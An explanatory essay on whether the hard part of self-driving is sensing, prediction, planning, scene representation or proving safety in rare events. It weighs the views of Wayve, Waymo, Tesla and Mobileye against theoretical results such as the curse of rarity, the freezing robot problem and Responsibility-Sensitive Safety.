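# Prediction, decision-making and world representation in the difficulty of self-driving

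## What a self-driving car has to do, and where the difficulty is said to lie

In a self-driving car, software does all of the driving, with no person on hand to take over. A car with driver assistance may also steer and brake, but a human remains responsible for watching the road. Much of the modern work goes back to competitions that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, sponsored between 2004 and 2007. *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus, 2018) describes the methods of those years as suited only to fairly low speeds and open surroundings with few moving obstacles.

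Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in ordinary traffic. The leading operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports around half a million paid trips a week across 15 US cities. Tesla, which sells cars with driver assistance and opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, had confirmed some 380,000 driverless miles by August 2026. The people who build these systems disagree about what remains difficult.

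Many engineers and researchers think the hard part of self-driving is now predicting what other road users will do, choosing an action, and representing the scene in a way that keeps what matters for driving, rather than sensing the road. Others think that cars still do not sense their surroundings well enough, that the task cannot be divided into these parts, or that the main obstacle is showing that a car is safe in situations that almost never occur.

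### One left turn, step by step

Suppose a self-driving car, in a country that drives on the right, is waiting at a junction to turn left. The light is green for both the car and oncoming traffic, so the car has to find a gap. Engineers call this an unprotected turn. A pedestrian stands near the kerb of the street the car is about to enter.

The first step is sensing, or collecting raw signals. Cameras record colour and fine detail, lidar measures shape with laser beams, and radar measures speed directly and works through fog and rain. Together they have to detect the traffic light, the oncoming cars and the pedestrian. Low sun can wash out a camera image. Darkness can also degrade it, because a camera depends on light from its surroundings, while lidar supplies its own. Waymo (2026) illustrates this difference with rain and snow on dark freeways. A van waiting to turn the other way can block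 the view altogether, though sensors can sometimes detect what is behind an obstruction. According to PodRocket's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov*, a Waymo car once detected a pedestrian behind a city bus from laser reflections off their feet.

Perception turns the raw signals into a description of what is around the car now, such as an oncoming car 80 metres away at 50 km/h, a pedestrian standing half a metre from the kerb, and a green light. The software may miss the pedestrian or get a number wrong. If the turn takes five seconds, the margin is thin, because the oncoming car arrives in 5.8 seconds. If that car is actually travelling at 60 km/h, it arrives in 4.8 seconds, while the turning car is still across its lane. Such mistakes are at least easy to recognise. In its safety methodology, Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and self-driving systems, points out that two people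 asked whether there is a car ahead will give the same answer, so engineers can count perception errors and work to reduce them.

The scene representation is the internal description that all later steps use. In the classic design it is a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and perhaps a turn signal, and a programmer decides which properties to include. Later steps cannot use anything the list leaves out. If it does not record where a pedestrian is looking, they cannot distinguish a person watching the traffic from a person reading a phone. This kind of failure is harder to notice than a missed car because everything in the list can be true even when the description is inadequate.

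Prediction means forecasting how other road users will move in the next few seconds. *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) defines it as estimating a probability distribution $P(Y \mid X, I)$, where $X$ is the road users' past movements, $I$ is the map, signs and lights, and $Y$ is the road users' future paths. The answer has to be a distribution because an oncoming driver may hold speed, brake, or accelerate to get through before the light changes. With three oncoming cars and one pedestrian, and three plausible futures for each, there are 81 combinations, most of them unrealistic. Even if perception correctly places the oncoming car 80 metres away at 50 km/h, its driver may accelerate gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, and arrive after 4.6 seconds. The result is the same near miss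 as before, this time caused by an error in prediction.

Planning chooses what the car itself will do. It covers the manoeuvre (go now or wait for the next gap) and the exact path and speed. In the notation of Hagedorn and colleagues it is a function that returns a single path,

$$Y_{EV} = f(X_{EV}, X_{SV}, I, Y_{SV}),$$

where $EV$ is the car itself, $SV$ stands for the surrounding vehicles, and $Y_{SV}$ is the forecast from the step before. The planner can pick too small a gap. It can also wait so long that traffic backs up behind, or commit to the turn and then stop for the pedestrian in the middle of the oncoming lane. Whether a given choice was a mistake is often a matter of opinion. One person would have yielded and another would have gone, and Mobileye adds that in planning "safer" is not always "better": a car that crept past every row of parked vehicles, in case a child ran out,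 would be very safe and would block the street.

The formula is also circular. It takes the forecast as an input, but the forecast depends on the plan, because the oncoming driver may slow down if the turning car edges forward.

Control, the last step, converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Schwarting and colleagues explain that a simple geometric model of the car is enough at low speed, but fast or violent manoeuvres need a model of the tyre forces. On a wet or icy junction, the car may run wide even if the planned path is good.

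### Modular and end-to-end systems

A modular system gives each of these steps its own software and connects the parts through interfaces that engineers design by hand. An end-to-end system uses one trained network to map sensor input to a path or to controls. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) say in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that the main attraction is training perception and planning together, instead of perfecting detection separately. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described such a network in a 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*. He estimated that thirty seconds of camera video and other input comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two, the next steering and acceleration commands.

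Engineers have a standard way to find out which part of a modular system failed. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng explains it using a self-driving pipeline with a car detector, a pedestrian detector and a path planner. When the system drives wrongly, engineers replace the car detector's output by hand with the perfect output. If the system then gets the case right, they attribute the error to car detection. If not, they do the same for pedestrian detection. If neither correction helps, they attribute the error to the planner. In his Stanford course slides, Ng applies the idea to a whole system at once by substituting the true answer for each component's output in turn and measuring how much the accuracy rises.

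The same logic can be applied to the car's logs from the left turn. If the software recorded 50 km/h for a car doing 60, perception failed. If it recorded the speed correctly but forecast that the driver would hold it, prediction failed. If the forecast gave a real chance that the driver would accelerate and the car turned anyway, planning failed. One weakness of the method is that any error the earlier corrections don't explain is attributed to the last part in the chain. Ng's book allows for this. According to the summary in 1Cademy's *Autonomous Driving Pipeline Example*, the pipeline lacks information if every part performs near human level on the inputs it gets but the whole car still drives far worse than a person. Ng's remedy in the example is to add a detector for lane markings.

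This procedure doesn't work on a pure end-to-end network, which contains no recorded speed or forecast that an engineer could correct. Hagedorn and colleagues note that in some designs one cannot even separate the components that do prediction from those that do planning. Elluswamy concedes that Tesla's older modular software was much easier to debug, but replies that engineers can prompt the end-to-end network for other outputs, such as a 3D map of occupied space, the state of the traffic lights or an explanation in plain language. These outputs help, but by his own account only the control commands matter in the car and the rest are auxiliary, so a correct answer about where the pedestrian stood does not establish that the pedestrian's position affected the steering command.

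Few current systems are at either extreme. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, uses "end-to-end" to mean a training method that also works for systems with separate modules. Waymo's fleet runs on a network of this mixed kind, and an independent layer checks each path it proposes. In Mobileye's published transcript of its January 2026 earnings call, chief executive Amnon Shashua calls the argument over "data in/commands out" a "false debate" because, he says, no serious company builds cars that way. The extent to which engineers can tell which part failed therefore depends on how much the driving relies on intermediate results they can read and replace.

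### Wayve's argument of 2021

The fullest early statement that prediction and planning are the limit on self-driving comes from Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end driving systems. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) asked why self-driving cars had not spread after more than a decade of work. They judged that time and money could deal with regulation, cost and the labour of safety engineering. The remaining obstacle was scalability, meaning the ability of the decision-making software to cope quickly with new situations.

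They then went through the classical system part by part. They agreed that sensors with longer range and finer detail help on highways, but held that elsewhere there is already "sufficient raw information present to make a decision". They called perception extremely good, and largely a matter of labelled data, time and resources. They considered control well understood except on slippery roads, and said that computing a short path within given constraints worked well. That left behaviour prediction and behaviour planning. Behaviour prediction inherits every upstream error and depends on the car's own plan, so a predictor that works in isolation will always be somewhat wrong. They described behaviour planning, the choice of manoeuvre, as a highly engineered expert system with a large body of hand-written rules, and such systems are notoriously brittle.

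Their example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle belongs to neither part. A hand-made list of categories has "pedestrian" and "cyclist", but a person pushing a bicycle along the kerb is in a sense both, moving like a pedestrian while looking a good deal like a cyclist. If the system labels the person a cyclist, the predictor will forecast cycling speed and a path along the road. If it labels them a pedestrian plus a loose bicycle, the planner has to deal with two objects that always move together. The cameras recorded everything a human driver would need, and a good detector can find both the person and the bicycle, but the information is lost when the software fits the scene into its categories.

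There is little direct evidence for these claims. To show that prediction and planning were the limiting factor, Hawke and colleagues pointed to the research that the industry had published since 2018, especially large public datasets from nuTonomy, Waymo, Lyft and Argo, many of them aimed at motion prediction. This research shows where companies thought the open problems were, but not how much better a car would drive if those problems were solved. Researchers also work where data and publishable benchmarks are available. The claim that perception was mature rested on benchmark results too, and benchmark averages are a poor measure of the very rare misses that matter once no human is there to catch them. Wayve also had a product to promote, since its network does away with the hand-made interfaces that the paper criticises.

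Opinion at the time was divided. Three years earlier, Schwarting and colleagues had written in a review that computer vision could not yet reach error rates acceptable for driving, and had also listed interaction with other road users as unsolved. In January 2021, the year of the Wayve paper, Shashua gave a talk on the acceptable failure rate for a perception system. A caption in Spencer (2021), *Intel outlines AV limits of perception*, quotes him as saying that a system has to be "1,000 times better than these statistics".

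### Three claims inside one, and a definition

People who call prediction and planning "the bottleneck" may mean several things. Here, the bottleneck is the part whose improvement would most improve driving. A part can be very hard without being the bottleneck, if perfecting it would barely change how the car drives. Which part is the bottleneck can also depend on the place (a town or a highway), the system, and the target standard of safety.

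Under that definition, the Wayve paper contains three claims: better sensing would help little, better prediction and planning would help most, and the fault lies in the representation that joins the parts, so that a perfect predictor and planner behind a poor interface would still drive badly. The claims are separable. Someone who thinks that cameras suffice but the software reads them badly accepts the first claim and rejects the second. The second and third are in tension, because the second implies improving the parts and the third implies redrawing the boundaries between them. Hawke and colleagues saw this and mostly favored redrawing the boundaries, because they thought it unlikely that solving prediction and planning within the existing ones would be enough.

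### The rival views

Waymo argues that sensing still limits self-driving. The first lesson in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a mix of cameras, lidar and radar is "indispensable". Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios on 26 August 2026 that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing: "The AI can only make sense of what it sees" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Earlier that month, in a talk reported by Electrek, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that cameras are a reasonable choice for a system that should roughly match a human or assist one, since humans drive with eyes alone. He said a system that has to be far safer than a human needs many more "nines" of reliability (99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on), and each further nine takes about ten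 times the effort of the one before. With weak sensing, he said, the safety curve "flattens out way too early". He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside.

Cases like that show that cameras alone sometimes miss what lidar catches, but not how often this decides the outcome of a drive. Thirumalai's evidence that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed doesn't show how much the driving improves. His employer also has an interest in defending lidar because its fleet uses it, just as Tesla has an interest in defending cars without it.

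Tesla's position is the reverse. On 29 January 2026 Elluswamy told a machine-learning conference that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem". This is weaker support than people often assume for the view that prediction and planning are the hard part. New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* reports that he next said the cameras already have enough information and the problem is extracting it. Extracting information from camera images is perception. So Elluswamy agrees with Wayve that better sensors would help little, but he places at least part of the difficulty in perception, which Wayve called mature.

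In his 2025 talk he also gave the clearest statement of the view that the parts cannot be separated at all. He said the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information. A planner should know how uncertain each detection is, and hand-built interfaces carry that poorly. He showed a car that met a puddle on a two-way road and steered into the oncoming lane to get round it. The right choice depends on how bad the puddle is, how far ahead the road is visible and whether anyone is coming, and he doubted that engineers could write that trade-off down as an explicit cost function. In *Technical Speaking*, Hu (2025), an engineer at the self-driving company Motional, likewise lists lost information and accumulating errors among the faults of the traditional chain, and includes unprotected turns among the hard cases on which Motional trains its new planner.

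This is a strong argument about how to build a system but a weaker one about where the difficulty lies, since one part of a task can be harder than another even when a single network handles both. An experimenter can still give a planner the true positions of everything on the road and measure how much the driving improves. The argument does limit what the result means, because "perfect perception" in such an experiment covers only the things someone chose to include. Dolgov, whose company keeps separate modules, similarly acknowledged to Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

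The remaining rival explanation is that the difficulty lies in handling rare situations and proving that the car is safe in them. Engineers call these situations the long tail, because there are many kinds, each rare, that together are common. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (27 May 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose company Mobileye offers a tool for finding rare failures, argue that simply adding driving data brings improvement far too slowly. Common scenes have several acceptable responses, but a recording contains only one of them, so ordinary driving keeps sending noisy corrections through the network, which overwhelm the few lessons from rare events. In their simplified model, an event half as frequent takes four times as much training to learn. They also borrow a rate of improvement from language models, under which cutting errors a hundredfold would take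 about $10^{20}$ times as much data. That number is only illustrative, since nobody measured the rate on driving, but their argument that rare events take disproportionately more training to learn does not depend on it.

Learning to handle rare events is a different problem from proving that a car handles them, though the same people tend to worry about both. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives its standard as safety that is "proven, not just promised". In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say it is unsettled how safe is safe enough. McKinsey informally asked more than 40 industry leaders in November 2025 about the main challenges in driver assistance, and safety assurance came first with 23 per cent (*Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI*). Elluswamy named three difficulties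 of the end-to-end approach and called evaluation the hardest. The view that safety is hard to prove is compatible with any of the others, because a company may be unable to prove that its car is safe whichever part of the system is weakest.

Shashua also made the best recent argument for the original claim. On the January 2026 earnings call he said that planning needs far more training data than perception, because the car's actions change what other road users do, and that the amount could be unwieldy even for large fleets. He gave the example of a policeman signalling that the road ahead is blocked. A safety layer will keep the car from hitting him, but the car also has to work out that it should wait or take another route instead of trying to pass. Waymo, the company that insists most on sensors, also accepts that detecting the officer is not enough. Its engineers use nearly the same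 example, an officer giving hand signals at a crash site, to explain why they added a language model to their system.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a step needs a great deal of data or computation in principle, but not that the step limits today's cars. Experiments that give a planner the true state of the scene come closest to testing directly for a bottleneck, because they improve one part of the system and measure the effect on the driving, but their results hold only for the planner and simulator used. Driving policies trained from the start on ready-made descriptions of the scene show how good planning can get when the system doesn't have to perceive the scene itself.

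Accident investigations and recalls, including those of 2026, can show what a car registered and what it did next. They cover only the failures that happened, and the most frequent cause of crashes may not be the part most worth improving. A better test score shows that a change improved driving only if the score tracks how well the car drives. Crash statistics measure safety directly, but for the car as a whole. They can show the effect of one part only when two fleets differ in that part and little else.

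## Theoretical arguments that prediction and decision-making are hard

Even if the car waiting to turn left had perfect sensors that gave the exact position, speed and outline of everything around the junction, its software could not determine whether the oncoming driver was about to brake. What a driver does in the next few seconds depends partly on intention. Sensors register only bodies, lights and movement, which can be identical for two drivers with different intentions until one of them acts. Better sensors will therefore not reduce the forecast to a single future, and Hagedorn and colleagues treat uncertainty about intentions as inherent in the task. The forecast has several separate peaks, one for each thing the driver might do, and a predictor that averaged them would describe a future that no driver is likely to choose.

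The premises are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion than they seem to. Road users show their intentions through visible cues, such as a turn signal, a drift towards the lane line or a pedestrian's turned head, and a better camera picks up more of them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) lists understanding pedestrians' intentions among the advantages of cameras. Limited perception therefore accounts for some of what engineers call a prediction problem.

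The remaining uncertainty matters only when it changes the decision. The turn takes five seconds. If the oncoming car is 150 metres away at 50 km/h, it needs more than seven seconds to arrive even if its driver accelerates gently, so the turn is safe whichever of these the driver intends. If it is 40 metres away, the self-driving car should wait. The driver's intentions affect the decision only at distances in between, such as the 80 metres in the earlier example. Much other uncertainty, such as how the leaves on a roadside tree will move, does not affect the turn, which is why the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun argues for predicting in an abstract space that leaves out such detail.

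### Counting the possible futures

The four road users at the left turn had 81 joint futures. Eight road users with three options each have $3^8 = 6{,}561$, and nine have 19,683.

The car can ignore most of these combinations. Some are impossible, since two cars cannot occupy the same gap. Others differ only in details that don't affect the car, such as whether a driver who has already passed the junction speeds up or slows down. Road users who do not affect one another can also be handled separately. Hagedorn and colleagues describe a predictor called ScePT that divides traffic into small groups whose members interact strongly. If the eight road users consist of a group of three, a pair and three individuals, the predictor has to consider only 27 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 45 cases. This reduction depends on getting the groups right, and a pedestrian who steps out and makes a driver swerve can link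 two groups that were not interacting a second earlier.

Planning also involves too many possibilities to enumerate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe each surrounding car by six numbers: its position, speed and acceleration, along the lane and across it. Even if each number could take only ten values, one car would have $10^6$ possible states and eight cars would have $10^{48}$, far too many for a table of the best action in each. Searching through all sequences of actions is also infeasible, because choosing among ten sideways and ten lengthwise accelerations every tenth of a second gives $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ sequences for a single second of driving.

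Their solution was to plan in the terms a driving instructor uses, such as "follow the car in front of you". They allowed 16 sideways goals, 60 goals for speed and spacing, five ways to time the two together and three levels of aggressiveness. That makes 14,400 options, each of which can cover about ten seconds. Planning in larger units also makes learning easier. Starting a lane change now is worth almost as much as starting it a tenth of a second later, so measurement noise hides the difference. The difference between overtaking a truck and staying behind it is much larger.

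The argument from the number of joint futures is the weakest in this section. It rules out brute force, but engineers have other methods. It also applies to perception, where a network faces far more possible camera images than there are joint futures at a junction. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that deep learning has made great progress on problems with huge numbers of variables, including Go, which they put at $10^{360}$ states. But Go has fixed rules, so a program can work out the exact board after any move, whereas nobody has comparable rules for how a human driver responds when another car edges forward.

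### Other road users react

According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every pre-2010 study of robots moving among people used methods that forecast people's movements first and then planned the robot's. The objection to this order is that the forecast also depends on the plan, as in the left turn discussed earlier.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a dense enough crowd stops or makes a long and possibly dangerous detour. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) proves that this happens even if the robot's forecast gives the exact path of every person. The robot looks for the path with the lowest expected cost, which is the path's length plus penalties for collisions. It treats people's forecast paths as fixed, so as more people enter the same floor area, less free space remains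 and the cost of the best path grows without bound. Uncertainty makes this worse because it spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor. A few people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder can be enough to force a detour, even if they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

A more accurate forecast of each person doesn't cure this. A person who would step aside for the robot has no single future path, because what that person does depends on what the robot does. Trautman's remedy was to treat the robot as one more walker and forecast everyone together. He took the separate forecasts and multiplied them, for each pair of walkers at each moment, by

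$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how much room they keep and $\alpha$, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they avoid each other. For two walkers far apart the factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. As they come close to touching it falls to 0.1 or less, so futures with collisions become very unlikely, and in many of those that remain everyone gives way a little. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable joint future. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that everybody will make way for the robot, because it would produce an aggressive and potentially dangerous machine. If one person plainly isn't yielding, his model gives more weight to that evidence than to the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes round.

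*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs with a real robot. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. At densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control.

These runs took place in a Caltech dining hall where overhead cameras tracked the diners, so they barely tested the robot's own sensing. A dining hall also has no lanes or rules of priority, which settle many conflicts on a road in advance. The result should carry over best to places where a gap opens only if another driver makes one, such as a merge onto a full highway or a left turn across an unbroken stream of cars. On a quiet road, forecasting first and planning afterwards may work well. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian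 Crowds* (2018) repeats that perfect individual forecasts do not prevent freezing, but it also covers a perception problem, since people in the same crowds block the landmarks that a robot uses to locate itself.

One reply is that the car can replan often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot model all the reactions of other drivers, and rely on a new decision every tenth of a second to correct for what they left out. This works for small surprises but does not prevent freezing. Trautman's proof covers planners that replan with every new observation, since each new plan again treats other agents' paths as fixed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly avoid this problem by building in some reactions, such as assuming that the driver behind will slow down after a safe cut-in. A few such assumptions may be enough for much of ordinary driving.

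A planner can also use its influence on purpose. Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan proposed this for cars in *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions* (2016), and a longer version followed in 2018. For each path $u_R$ open to it, a planner of this kind works out the response $u_H^*(u_R)$ it expects from the human driver, and then chooses

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big),$$

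where $R$ scores the outcome for the car. The forecast is now inside the plan.

The same idea weakens the argument from hidden intentions, because a car can act to find out what somebody wants. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulation in which a self-driving car probes how fast a human driver would like to go. A planner that never probes will assume that the person wants to drive only as fast as the car does, since the person never has a reason to show otherwise. If the person prefers a high speed, the car slows down to block the way, and the person changes lanes. This approach relies on an accurate model of the human response. If the model is wrong, the car may brake in front of an impatient driver who stays in the lane.

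### Rare events give a weak signal

Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" is an argument about learning. A neural network learns by small changes to its parameters, in a direction estimated from batches of examples. The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), divides driving into normal events, which on average contribute nothing to that direction, and safety-critical events, which contain the useful information. It compares the ordinary estimate of the direction with one that sets the contribution of every normal event to zero. Both are correct on average, but if safety-critical events make up a share $\rho$ of the examples, the ordinary estimate has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance. For $\rho = 10^{-6}$, the value Liu and Feng used as an illustration in 2022, its variance is at least a million times as large.

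When critical events become rarer, the useful signal shrinks in proportion to $\rho$ while the noise from normal driving stays the same. The number of examples needed for a given relative precision therefore grows as $1/\rho^2$, the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua found in their 2026 model. An event half as frequent requires four times as many examples. Ignoring the normal events reduces the growth to $1/\rho$, which requires far fewer examples, but someone still has to find the critical events, which occur in about one scene in a million.

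The theorem assumes that normal driving contributes nothing on average and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. Liu and Feng defend the second assumption mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's point about the noisy corrections from ordinary driving implies that the noise does not fade even after a network has mastered ordinary driving.

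Liu and Feng acknowledge that people are an obvious counterexample, since they typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Rarity is therefore an obstacle to learning from driving data alone, and a system with general knowledge may partly avoid this problem. Their suggestions include using large language models and training mainly on rare events. Training on rare events takes more than collecting crashes. The 2022 version explains that the network also needs near misses, and that much of the run-up to a recorded crash contains nothing useful.

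The theorem applies to perception as well as to prediction and planning. In perception, according to Liu and Feng, common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing data-rebalancing methods usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. In prediction, a small error about a jaywalker's path causes either a needless stop or a collision. The argument therefore supports the view that the long tail is the main difficulty, whichever part of the system it affects.

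Planning may be harder to test than perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that engineers can test new perception software on old recordings, because what the cameras record depends little on how the car drives. A new planner changes how other road users behave, so old recordings no longer show what would have happened. A simulator helps only if it reproduces human reactions, and one that matches reality for one planner may fail for the next if the new planner makes an odd move that confuses human drivers.

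### Learning in parts or all at once

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that dividing the task into meaningful parts can greatly reduce the data a system needs. If the car may fail in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations, a tester needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples to distinguish a system that fails at rate $\varepsilon$ from one that fails twice as often. With fewer examples, too few failures would turn up to tell them apart. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see no way around this for an end-to-end system, and they expect training to need several orders of magnitude more examples than testing.

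In a modular system, some failures require several things to go wrong together. To hit another vehicle, for example, the detector has to miss it and it has to be in a dangerous position. If $g$ is a failure that requires all of the events $z_1, \ldots, z_T$, then

$$P[g] \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P[z_t],$$

where $c$ measures how far the events are from being independent ($c = 1$ if they are fully independent). Testers can check each event separately. After a million examples without an error, and accepting a one per cent chance of being wrong, their formula guarantees an undivided system a failure rate below about 2 in 100,000. If the failure requires two independent errors, and neither occurs in the same million examples, the guaranteed rate is about 4.5 in ten billion.

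The result depends on near-independence and two further assumptions. The first is that vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think this reasonable because such vehicles are close, and because rare types of vehicle are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. But a truck lying on its side across the lane is both unusual and directly ahead. The second assumption is that the system almost never fails while all its parts are working. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the probability of such failures, such as a sudden tyre explosion, to be close to zero. Wayve and Elluswamy dispute this second assumption. In Wayve's example of a person pushing a bicycle, the car can go wrong even though every part worked as designed.

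The comparison also favours the modular side, because only the modular bound relies on assumptions about how errors combine. A company could build two end-to-end networks separately, have one check the other, and benefit from nearly independent errors in much the same way.

Recent theory about language models that reason in steps gives mixed results on whether training on final answers alone takes more examples. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when training shows every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps. When training shows only the final answer, it can grow, but at most in proportion to the number of steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates an earlier result that this growth is unavoidable for some problems. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) includes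 an opposite case, where the end-to-end task needs no examples but the single step is hard to learn. This can happen when the final answer does not depend on what the step works out. In driving, a car may have to stop for an obstacle whether it is a mattress or a dead animal, so the decision can be easier than the classification. The comparison with driving is loose because these models repeat the same learned step, unlike the chain of steps in a car. If it held, end-to-end training would need modestly more examples for a chain of only three or four steps.

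Even if the 2016 result holds in full, it is a reason to train on labelled intermediate steps. It does not imply that planning is harder than perception, and the main example in its proof is a perception task, vehicle detection.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car might not need exact prediction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which the car only has to be ready for the worst that others could reasonably do, without forecasting what they will do. The rules are an attempt to express the legal duty of care mathematically. Under them, a driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, should take care where the view is blocked, and should avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

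For following another car, the rule gives a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it might accelerate before it responds, $b_{\min}$ is the least it will then brake, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the front car might brake. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms sum to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

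Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 metres during the response time at its original speed, another 0.375 metres because it accelerates, and 57.8 metres while it brakes from 21.5 metres per second. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres, a little over two seconds of driving.

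The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the rear car could also count on braking at 8 m/s², it would need only about 14 metres. If it had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption.

The rule needs no probabilities for what the front driver will do. The car also doesn't have to consider every combination of road users' possible futures. It checks each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit, so eight road users mean eight checks. A proof by induction shows that if everyone follows the rules, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, made with theorem-proving software, that the lengthwise part is safe and optimal. The rules also allow some of the cooperation that the freezing robot lacked, since a car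 without priority may enter a junction as long as the car with priority can still stop in time.

The rules leave most of the driving open. They exclude some gaps for the left turn, but they do not determine which of the remaining gaps to take or how long to wait before the delay becomes a problem. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the approach as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into checkable conditions.

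Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values that the guarantee assumes, such as the front car's maximum braking. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. If the front car brakes harder than the agreed maximum, the guarantee no longer holds, and Liu and Feng doubt that engineers can verify assumptions of this kind for all rare events.

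The rules also assign responsibility, which is different from preventing harm. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian facing a red light stands at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. A good human driver who noticed the pedestrian staring at a phone might have slowed down anyway, but the rules do not require that kind of prediction. When another driver has already broken the rules, the car has to look for an evasive manoeuvre. It then needs a forecast, but only the simple one that the other driver will carry on as before.

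### How rare perception errors have to be

All these rules take the positions, speeds and priorities of other road users as given, so a car can follow them and still crash because it missed something. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of no more than one accident caused by such a failure in $10^9$ hours of driving. Checking this directly would take more than $10^9$ hours of recordings, about as much as 3.3 million American cars drive in a year.

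The paper proposes using three redundant subsystems, based on different technologies, that each judge whether the situation is dangerous, with the majority deciding. If each subsystem misses dangers and raises false alarms with probability at most $p$ for each type of error, then the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most $6cp^2$, where $c$ again measures the departure from independence. With $p = 10^{-5}$ and independent errors this is $6 \times 10^{-10}$, so about $10^5$ examples are enough to test each subsystem, instead of $10^9$. This depends on the subsystems' errors rarely coinciding, but cameras and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow. The paper argues that they fail differently, since a camera tends to miss objects in bad weather while lidar may report objects that are not there.

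Small perception errors can also matter. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, a five-metre error in the vehicle's position is only about three per cent of the distance. But it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's own lane, which calls for immediate firm braking, or parked at the side of the road. Dolgov's point about the effort needed for each further "nine" of reliability applies to perception as much as to planning.

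Whether perception or planning is further from the level it needs depends on actual error rates, which these arguments don't include. Suppose one car overlooks a dangerous object once in 100,000 hours and misjudges a gap once in 1,000 hours, and another car has the two rates reversed. For both cars, other road users' intentions are equally hidden, dangerous events are equally rare, and the required distance to the car in front is the same 43 metres. Yet better planning would prevent most of the first car's errors and very few of the second's. Finding out which of the two today's cars resemble requires measuring how they fail.

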